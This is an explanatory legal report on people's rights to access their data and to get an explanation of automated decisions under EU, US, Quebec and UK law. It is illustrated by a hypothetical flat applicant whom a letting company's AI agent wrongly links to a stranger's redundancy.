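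Under the judgment, people whose requests a controller wrongly ignores can also claim compensation for the breach of the access right itself. The harm can be losing control over their data or not knowing whether the controller is using it. They must show that they actually suffered this harm and that their own conduct was not its main cause.

A commentary on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes the threshold for refusing a request as strict and hard to meet in practice. Ana's request would not meet it, because she gave the company her data to get a flat and wants to know what it did with that data.

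She may also want the data as evidence for a dispute, and the law currently allows requests for that purpose. In *FT v DW* (C-307/22), a patient who suspected mistakes in his dental treatment asked for his records. The Court held in 2023 that the dentist had to provide a first copy free of charge, even if the patient wanted it for reasons unrelated to data protection.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

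In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing that rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It wanted to let controllers refuse requests from people who use the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". It also wanted to lower the burden of proving that a request is excessive, and to treat overly broad requests as excessive.

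These changes would hurt Ana. The company could say that she was really preparing a dispute about a flat. It could also complain that her request for "everything you have about me" was too broad, although she could hardly be more specific, since she does not know that the agent searched for her name.

*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases. In one, six Uber drivers used access requests to find out how the platform's systems matched, priced and rated them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld claims against Uber and a similar company, Ola, and ordered both to disclose data and information about some of their automated systems. The institute argues that the changes would make such a result harder to achieve, because a platform could object that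 the drivers were gathering evidence for an employment dispute. This is a trade union body's prediction of how courts would read a new text, but the objection follows quite directly from the Commission's wording.

The member states have moved away from that wording. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, drops the test of purpose and the lower burden of proof. The controller would instead have to demonstrate an "abusive intention", such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation, or offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. This is close to *Brillen Rottler*, but the draft also gives the example of a request intended "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A company in court against a rejected applicant might try to use that phrase to refuse an ordinary request for evidence.

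The Commission also wants to change Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. There is an exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract. A person can currently argue that automation was not necessary because a human could have decided equally well. Under the proposal, that alone would no longer be enough to rule out the exception. Turki describes a second Uber case, in which the company deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement. According to the study, Uber would be in a stronger position under the new test, since it could call automated fraud detection necessary for its contracts with drivers.

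The Commission would also turn the right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early Council compromise appeared to keep the structure of Article 22. The June draft likewise describes Article 22 as a right with exceptions, but it still lets a company automate a decision a human could have made, as the Commission proposed. The letting company could therefore argue that its agent's refusals were necessary even if it had staff who could read applications.

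A third change would have affected who has to answer access requests. The Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. A firm that scored people under code numbers could then have told them that it held no personal data about them. The EU's data protection authorities opposed this in February 2026. White reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The member states would instead add rules on data that organisations have separated from people's names.

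The Commission presents the package as simplification and estimates that it could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. More than 100 civil society organisations have criticised it, as has AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, which objects to allowing access only for data protection purposes. By contrast, *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, an article by Sweden's main business confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, criticises the Council for backing away from simpler rules.

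The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The article describes disagreements over cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, but none over access. Parliament has not yet settled its position. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores members of Parliament on privacy, counts more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl expects Parliament to reach a position in February 2027, after which it can start negotiating a final text with the Council. Until that text takes effect, a company must answer a request like Ana's under the existing rules.

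## When does EU law require an explanation of an automated decision?

Through an access request, Ana could see her score of 0.70 and the web page about another woman's redundancy without learning how the page affected the score. EU law entitles her to that explanation only for certain kinds of decision. The main rule is Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions as defined in Article 22. Newer rights to an explanation in the AI Act and the EU's consumer credit rules cover some decisions that the GDPR does not.

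### Which decisions count as automated?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Three conditions must hold: there is a decision about a person, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Ana's refusal seems to meet all three. The agent produces the score, and the company applies its cut-off without considering the case further. The refusal doesn't take away a legal right, since nobody owed her a tenancy, but it affects her significantly. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and being refused a flat is about as serious.

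The word "solely" gives companies the most room to argue. The letting company could have an employee click "confirm" on each refusal and then say that a human had decided. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, this doesn't count as human involvement. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must review it and consider all the relevant data.

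A company may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards. The letting company would probably rely on the contract exception, which the EU may soon widen. Ana could then insist that a human review her case, but she would have little to tell them because she does not know what went wrong.

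Article 22 does not list an explanation among its safeguards. Recital 71 mentions one, but a recital can only help courts interpret the articles. The nearest binding text is Article 15(1)(h), which requires a controller to tell people, on request, whether it makes automated decisions about them. At least for decisions under Article 22, the controller must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

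### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2016, before the GDPR applied, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the law would in effect let people ask why an algorithm had made a decision. They wrote for machine learning researchers and saw the law as a reason to build models that people can interpret. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions and which inputs matter most.

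*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, distinguishes an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision. It argues that the GDPR required only the general kind. The letting company could give Ana that kind before she applied, by telling her that its agent considers income, bank records and public information, and that the company refuses anyone who scores 0.50 or above. It could tell her only afterwards that the redundancy page had raised her score.

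The GDPR's text offered good evidence against a right to an explanation of individual decisions. The binding safeguards in Article 22 leave out explanation. This looks deliberate, because Parliament had proposed including it in the binding text, but the final compromise left it in a recital. The wording of Article 15(1)(h) also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which list what controllers must tell people about data they collect or obtain. Controllers often have to give that information before making any decision, so the wording could hardly refer to the reasons for one.

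Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that this reading gave too little weight to the word "meaningful". They argued that the information has to make sense to the person who gets it, who is rarely an engineer, and be good enough for them to exercise their rights. They also doubted that general and specific explanations can be separated so clearly. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, someone who knows how it works and what its input was can work out why it gave a particular result.

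That argument is weaker for an agent, which might choose different searches on a second run. A general description of how it works would not reveal that it had opened a page about a stranger, so Ana needs an explanation of her own case more than an applicant with a conventional credit score does.

The textual arguments reflected a disagreement about whether a right to contest a decision implies a right to know the reasons for it. The Court of Justice interprets EU law by its wording, context and purpose, so neither side could be sure of winning.

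### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

The Court first had to decide who makes an automated decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. When the applicant asked about the score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

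The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated* explains that this applies where another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, continue or end a contract with the person. Otherwise only the lender would have had to explain the score, and it did not know how the agency had calculated it. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they never invoke it.

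Suppose the letting company bought Ana's score from a tenant-screening firm, and a clerk signed each refusal. If the clerk nearly always followed the score, the screening firm would owe Ana the explanation. It is unclear how often the clerk would have to disagree with the score before the firm no longer owed her one. The German court in *SCHUFA* had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so the Court of Justice did not need to set a threshold.

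### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the company must explain

*SCHUFA* did not settle how much the explanation must contain. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her more. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

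In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken Article 15(1)(h), or had at least failed to justify its silence. That ruling became final, but the agency gave CK nothing further, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the agency had already said enough. CK then sued the city. The Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included:

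- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result, adopting neither the agency's view nor the expert's. The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The Court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand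 how the controller used the data.

The Court reached this result partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. "Meaningful" corresponds to "useful" in Dutch and Portuguese, "relevant" in Romanian and "important" in Polish, and the judges decided that the information must be all of these. They also considered the law's purpose, reasoning that the right to contest a decision would not protect people who did not understand the reasons for it, because they could not contest it effectively.

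Selbst and Powles had made largely the same argument. The Court cited recital 71 in support, although Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had pointed out that the recital is not binding. The sceptics were right about the limits, however, since the judgment concerns automated decisions under Article 22 and gives nobody a right to the full algorithm.

A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy Article 15(1)(h), because neither is concise and intelligible. If the letting company sent Ana the agent's whole trace, it would still have to tell her in plain language how it reached its decision. The Court held that complexity does not remove the duty to explain, so the company could not refuse on the grounds that the agent is too complicated.

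For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a description of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation and has the same weakness. The company could tell Ana, "With six months of regular deposits, you would have passed," without revealing the mistake about the redundancy. The judgment does not specify which changes a controller must describe. But the company would still have to make clear to Ana which data it had used, so it could hardly leave out a page that had contributed to her score.

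The words "actually applied" may matter even more for AI agents. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the favourable result it showed CK and the one behind the refusal. A plausible account of how such scores usually arise would not be enough. A letting company that only forwarded its AI agent's own account of its reasons would risk giving a similarly inadequate explanation.

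CK also wanted to know whether she must be able to verify the explanation. The Court treated checking the accuracy of her personal data as part of the general right of access, but it did not hold that the explanation must contain enough for her to test it independently. If Ana suspected that her explanation was untrue, she would probably need an authority or a court to investigate.

### Trade secrets

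Controllers often object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. Under the EU's trade secrets directive, information qualifies as a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

A company that claims a trade secret must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the comparison scores that the expert wanted for CK. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

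*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer law blog, calls the procedure a first step because consumers still cannot directly demand the weights that credit agencies claim as secrets. This is a real limitation, since the letting company might argue that applicants would manipulate their applications if they knew its cut-off of 0.50, and Ana would have to wait while an authority considered this. But the procedure applies only to what the company claims is protected. Ana most needs to know that the company used a public web page, and it could hardly call that a secret.

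The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute, so CK's case went back to Vienna, where the Administrative Court had to decide what the agency had to give her. By then, more than five years had passed since a court first ruled in her favour. On 11 March 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for credit agencies to make its members aware of the judgment.

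An Austrian court ruled against a credit agency in another case, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. The agency had sent a three-page reply to a person's request in November 2018. The court partly upheld the complaint, finding that the agency had not explained enough about the purposes of the processing or the logic of the automated decision. Both cases suggest that Austrian courts will enforce the right to an explanation, but that a person who needs a phone contract or a flat this month cannot count on getting one in time.

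### Two newer rights

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act contained no individual rights or remedies for the people whom AI systems affect, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) recounts. The final Act includes a right to an explanation in Article 86. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, which gives the current text, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. The system must belong to one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, migration and access to essential services. (Article 86 excludes one listed use, critical infrastructure.)

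Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so it can apply even when a human makes the decision, such as when a recruiter reads an AI system's assessment of a candidate, thinks about it and rejects the candidate. The effect on the person must be legal or similarly significant, as under the GDPR, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply wherever the GDPR's right to an explanation does. But the words "to the extent" may allow Article 86 to apply in some of these cases, for instance if the GDPR explanation did not cover some element of the decision. BEUC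 also argues that courts should interpret Article 86 in the light of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because both provisions use the word "meaningful" and both are supposed to help people use their other rights. The argument is reasonable, but the Court has not yet ruled on it.

BEUC wants official guidelines to direct deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse. Article 86 sets no deadline and contains no rules on how a deployer must justify a refusal.

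The other new right is in Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225. It applies when a lender's assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if a human makes the decision. The consumer can demand human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation, a chance to express their own view, and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. Lenders must tell consumers about this right.

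| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with such effects, that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
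| **Who must explain** | The controller, which can be a firm that only supplies the score | The deployer | The lender |
| **What they must explain** | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and the significance and expected consequences | The AI system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision |
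| **Start date** | 25 May 2018 | 2 August 2026, but with little practical effect before 2 December 2027 | 20 November 2026 |

Of the three, only the credit right combines an explanation with a review in a single provision and also covers decisions that humans make. However, it applies through national law, so a borrower in a country that has not yet adopted the necessary rules cannot normally enforce the directive directly against a private lender.

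### Has the EU postponed Article 86?

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the date originally set for most of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before that date because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. It postpones three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. These sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk and most of the duties of their providers and deployers. The regulation does not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

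Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it depends on the classification rule in Article 6, which does not apply yet. In December 2025, the European Commission told the member states that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect (*AI Omnibus Q&A session*, 2025). The amendments were still a proposal then, but the final text postpones Article 6 in the same way, so the reasoning still holds.

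A presentation by the Commission does not bind the courts. A rejected job applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already public. But the list's heading refers back to Article 6, so the Commission's interpretation is stronger.

Another amendment could delay the right further for some people. If a system was already on the market before the high-risk rules begin to apply, the amended Article 111 applies the AI Act to its operators, including deployers, only if its design later changes significantly. An employer still using an unchanged recruitment system from 2026 could therefore argue even in 2028 that it owed candidates no explanation. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

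According to its recital, this amendment is meant to give providers time to adapt, which suggests that lawmakers were not thinking about the right to an explanation. But the article's wording covers the whole Act. Companies that often replace the language model behind an agent may lose the exemption quickly if courts regard a replacement as a significant change of design.

The credit directive required member states to adopt national laws by 20 November 2025 and to apply them from 20 November 2026.

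### What Ana could demand

Ana has a strong claim to an explanation under the GDPR because the letting company refused her automatically. The company should explain in plain language that it used her form, her bank statement, a web page and a note of her earlier enquiry, how these led to "income unstable", and how her score led to the refusal. Once she learned that the company had connected her with a redundancy, she could tell it that she was not the woman on the web page and ask a human to reconsider.

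Article 86 would not help Ana now, and it might not help her after December 2027. Annex III does not list tenant screening. It does list systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness, and the AI Act's recitals mention housing among the services that such evaluations can affect. Ana could argue that scoring the stability of her income is a way of evaluating her creditworthiness. The company might answer that its agent assesses tenants rather than borrowers, or that the agent's provider designed it for general office work.

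If the provider had not intended this use, Ana could reply that a company can take on the provider's duties by putting a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. The Commission's guidelines may clarify the boundary. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Commission published a draft in May 2026, and the final version is due by August 2027.

The Consumer Credit Directive does not cover an ordinary tenancy, because the letting company is not lending Ana money. If she applied for a loan to pay the deposit on another flat, and the lender's software also concluded "income unstable", the lender would have to explain and review its assessment at her request. This would apply even if a loan officer had made the decision. Ana would therefore have more rights against the lender than against a letting company whose staff made the decisions, even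 though both had the same inference from the same bank statement.

### Decisions that none of these rights reach

A small change to the letting company's procedure could leave Ana without a right to an explanation. Suppose an employee reads the agent's notes on each applicant, considers the applicant's savings, calls a previous landlord and then decides. The notes on Ana include "applicant made redundant", and the employee believes this and refuses her.

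The employee was meaningfully involved in the refusal, so it was not solely automated. Ana could argue under *SCHUFA* that the employee drew strongly on the agent's conclusion, but this would be hard to show if the employee had weighed other evidence and sometimes disagreed with the agent. The credit rules do not apply to a tenancy, and Article 86 does not apply if Annex III does not cover tenant screening. In that case, no provision would require the company to tell her that the supposed redundancy was the reason.

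An ordinary access request might still reveal the false statement, but not whether it affected the decision. The phrase "at least in those cases" in Article 15(1)(h) leaves some room to argue that controllers should explain other decisions too. The data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines describe doing so as good practice, not an obligation.

Employers and others who use systems listed in Annex III will find it harder to avoid explaining a decision by adding a human reviewer. If Ana applied for a job in 2028 and a recruiter relied on the same false note from a new high-risk system, Article 86 should entitle her to an explanation. The gap therefore mainly concerns human decisions that involve neither a listed use nor consumer credit. In those cases, adding a careful human reviewer may improve a company's decisions, but it also removes the applicant's right to an explanation.

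Ranking people may also count as a solely automated decision, but this is less clear. An agent might sort 200 applications for a flat and show the best ten to an employee, who chooses a tenant from them. The company could say that a human made the decision, but no human considered the other 190 applications. If Ana came 140th, she could argue that the ranking was a solely automated decision to exclude her. The reasoning in *SCHUFA* supports her, since in her case the employee's choice depended entirely on the ranking.

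Some inferences lead to no identifiable decision. Smart glasses may identify a bystander, or an assistant may guess a friend's finances from a shared inbox, without either person ever being refused anything. All three rights require a decision or a credit assessment, so neither person could use them to find out how the system reached its conclusion.

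## What can people see and challenge under laws outside the EU?

Under EU law, the employee who read a false note about Ana's redundancy and refused her may not owe her an explanation, because a human made the decision. Several laws outside the EU would treat that refusal much like an automated one. The oldest, in the United States, regulate the information used in a decision and the reasons for it, whether a person or a machine decides.

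### US credit law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates firms that gather or evaluate information about people and supply it to others for decisions about credit, insurance, jobs or housing. These firms include credit bureaus and tenant-screening companies. Suppose Ana applied for a flat in the United States, and the letting company bought a report on her from a screening firm that had found the redundancy page.

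If the letting company refused Ana even partly because of the report, it must send her an adverse action notice. In the notice, the company must name the screening firm, state that this firm did not make the decision, and tell Ana that she can dispute the report and, within 60 days, request a free copy of her file. If the company used a credit score, it must also give her the score and the main factors that lowered it.

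The screening firm must then show Ana the information in her file, its sources, and who recently received a report on her. It does not have to show her risk scores or other predictions, so she would see the redundancy page and where it came from, but might not see the conclusion "income unstable".

A dispute proceeds as follows:

1. Ana tells the screening firm that she is not the woman on the page. She can attach evidence, such as a letter from her employer.
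2. Within five business days, the firm forwards the dispute to whoever supplied the information, who must investigate and report back. If the firm took the page from the web itself, there may be no supplier to ask, and the firm has to check the page alone.
3. The firm has 30 days to finish, or up to 45 if Ana sends more relevant information in the meantime. It can stop early if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous, but it must tell her why.
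4. The firm corrects or deletes anything that is inaccurate or incomplete, or that it cannot verify.
5. It sends Ana the result in writing within five business days of finishing. She can ask how it checked the information, and can have it notify recent recipients of a deletion.
6. If the firm keeps the item, Ana can add a short statement of her side to the file.

The duty to delete unverifiable information helps Ana a great deal, because she doesn't have to prove that the page is about someone else. But the process only corrects the file. The letting company doesn't have to reconsider her application, and it may have let the flat by then. Job applicants are better protected, since an employer must send them a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it.

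*TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021, involved a mistake very similar to Ana's. A car dealership refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because the credit bureau TransUnion had flagged him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. When Ramirez requested his file, TransUnion sent him a copy that left out the alert and disclosed the alert in a separate letter. The lawsuit covered 8,185 people with such alerts. The Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could sue in federal court over the inaccurate alerts, because the others had not shown a concrete harm.

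In Ana's actual case, the letting company used its own agent to search the web instead of buying a report. A company that gathers information only for its own decisions is not a consumer reporting agency, so the Act would give her no notice, no file and no dispute procedure. If an outside vendor ran the agent, the vendor's status under the Act would depend on whether it assembled or evaluated information about applicants itself or only supplied software.

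The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires lenders to explain refusals, but not to show applicants their files. A lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under the regulation that implements the Act, citing internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough, so "Your score was 0.70 and our limit is 0.50" would be inadequate.

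The reasons can still be very short. Under the regulation's official commentary, a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. A lender that relied on the redundancy page might write "temporary or irregular employment", one of the reasons on the regulation's sample form. Ana would realise that something was wrong, but not that the lender had confused her with someone else. The Act also generally doesn't apply to an ordinary tenancy, because a landlord who collects rent in advance is not extending credit.

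### California: the inference, but perhaps not the page

The California Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to build a profile of, for example, someone's characteristics, behaviour or abilities. In a 2022 opinion, the state's Attorney General concluded that a business must disclose such inferences on request, even if it generated them itself from public sources. Ana could therefore see the inference "income unstable".

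If Ana lived in California, she might not see the page behind the conclusion. The Act excludes publicly available information, including information from widely distributed media, from its definition of personal information. It also requires a business to disclose only the categories of its sources, so "public websites" could be enough. She might therefore learn only the conclusion under the Act, whereas credit reporting law would show her only the evidence.

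Further rules apply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. A business that automates a significant decision, including one about housing, must tell people on request what the system's output was, how the system processed their information to produce it, and how the business used it. The business must also let people either opt out of the automated process beforehand or appeal afterwards to a human who can overturn the decision. There are exceptions, including for some hiring and admissions systems.

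These rules have the same weakness as the EU's right to an explanation, because they cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making. A decision falls outside the rules if a reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. Many landlords are also too small to be covered. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the California law applies only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information.

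### Minnesota: questioning the result

Since 31 July 2025, people in Minnesota have had a right to question the result of profiling, a right the law firm Perkins Coie calls unique among state privacy laws. The statute, *Consumer Personal Data Rights*, applies when a company profiles someone "in furtherance of decisions" with legal or similarly significant effects. The person can learn why the profiling led to the decision and review the personal data the company used. Where feasible, the company must also say what the person could have done to get a different decision and what they could do next time.

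If a profiling decision turns out to have relied on inaccurate data, the person can have the data corrected and the decision re-evaluated. Most correction rights do not include re-evaluation, but in Minnesota the letting company would have to assess Ana again after removing the redundancy page. The statute does not require a human to reassess her, so the company could rerun the agent without the page.

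The wording also seems to cover decisions that humans make using a profile. A neighbouring paragraph lets people opt out of profiling for "automated decisions", but the right to question a result refers to "decisions" without the word "automated". If the legislature chose this difference deliberately, an employee who read the agent's assessment and then refused Ana would have to tell her why.

The right is weaker when the data are accurate but don't justify the conclusion. Ana could question whether two irregular deposits make an income unstable, and the company would have to give its reason, but it would have to re-evaluate its conclusion only if the data were inaccurate. The company is the first to judge whether they were. It normally has 45 days to respond, and if it refuses to act, Ana can appeal within the company and then complain to the state's Attorney General. The company doesn't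 have to reveal trade secrets.

Under Minnesota's law, Ana might not see the redundancy page either, because the state's definition of personal data also excludes publicly available information. She could argue that the exclusion does not fit a page that the company wrongly treated as about her. Most small businesses are exempt from these duties. Enforcement became slightly stricter on 31 January 2026, when companies lost the option of avoiding a penalty by correcting a violation within 30 days, according to Centraleyes' *Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act*.

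### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and users of high-risk systems, but it never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, and that a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it. Unless it is delayed, the new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

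The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers home leases, jobs, lending, insurance, education, health care and essential public services. A company must notify people that it uses an automated system, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the system's part in it. It must also explain how to request the types, categories and sources of the personal data used. The person can then correct inaccurate data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", have a human review and reconsider the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence and not simply defer to the system.

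A system materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law can therefore cover the decision to refuse Ana even if an employee made it. It exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a human, and the company might claim this exemption if its agent had only noted "applicant made redundant". But a system loses the exemption if it produces an inference that materially influences the outcome, and the claim that Ana was the woman on the page was an inference.

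The state's Attorney General must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would give people much more than the statute clearly does. If an inference was one of the principal reasons for a refusal, the company's notice would have to identify the inference and the personal data behind it. The company would have to disclose any score it used. On request, it would also have to name each source, including the original source of anything it bought from a data broker.

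A revised draft followed on 6 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, describes and criticises it. The revised draft still requires companies to name their sources, and presumes that they know where their vendors got the data. It treats final scores and inferences as personal data that a company must disclose in full on request. It also presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. A company can rebut this last presumption, for example by showing that its employee independently reviewed substantial information.

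Crenshaw objects that the word "categories" in the statute's phrase "types, categories, and sources" would be redundant if companies had to name every source. This is not very convincing, because a category is the kind of data a company used, while a source is where the data came from. The practical objection is more convincing, because a company that buys data through several intermediaries may not know who collected it first, and the revised draft would sometimes give it only 15 days to list every third party that holds the relevant data. Crenshaw also warns that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a proprietary model operates. That risk seems small when one applicant sees one score, but it grows if many applicants pool their scores. At the same stage, the privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

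Colorado's correction right excludes opinions, predictions and scores. Ana could have the redundancy removed from her file, but she could not demand that the company lower the 0.70. She would have to ask for the human review and hope the reviewer reached a different conclusion. If the company ignored her, she could not sue under the new law, since only the Attorney General can enforce it, and companies will often get 60 days to fix a violation first.

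### Quebec and the United Kingdom

Quebec's private-sector privacy law has regulated automated decisions since September 2023. A business that makes a decision about a person exclusively by automated processing must tell the person so no later than when it announces the decision. On request, it must disclose the personal information it used, the person's right to correct that information, and "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters" that led to the decision. It must also let the person put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

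Unlike the GDPR, Quebec's rule does not require the decision to have significant effects, so Ana would not have to show that losing a flat is serious enough. The rule also has no minimum company size. However, it applies only to decisions based "exclusively" on automated processing. If an employee took a real part in the decision, Ana would have to rely on her general right of access, which would show her the information but not the reasons.

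The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU but has since relaxed those on automated decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026. Companies may now generally automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, though stricter limits apply to special category data, such as data on health or ethnicity. Companies must tell people about the decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. As in the EU, these rules don't apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement.

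The UK's right of access still covers much the same information as the EU's, but UK law now says explicitly that a company only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. British courts can consider the EU ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but it does not bind them.

### Which law would have shown Ana the page?

The table compares the laws. The Colorado row describes the statute, with additions from the draft rules marked as such.

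| Law | Inputs shown | Source shown | Reasons given | Correction | Human review | Do partly automated decisions count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US Fair Credit Reporting Act** | Yes, the reporting firm's file | Yes | Only the main factors in a credit score | Yes, and deletion of unverifiable items | No | Yes |
| **US Equal Credit Opportunity Act** | No | No | Yes, the principal reasons | No | No | Yes |
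| **California** | Yes, including inferences but not public information | Categories only | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, under the general privacy law | Appeal or opt-out from 2027, with exceptions | For access to data, but not for reasons or review |
| **Minnesota** | Yes, but not public information | No | Yes | Yes, with re-evaluation | Not required | Probably |
| **Colorado, from 2027** | Types and categories, and the data on request | Yes; by name in the drafts | The system's role; principal reasons in the August draft | Yes, but not of scores or opinions | Yes, where commercially reasonable | Yes, if the output materially influenced the decision |
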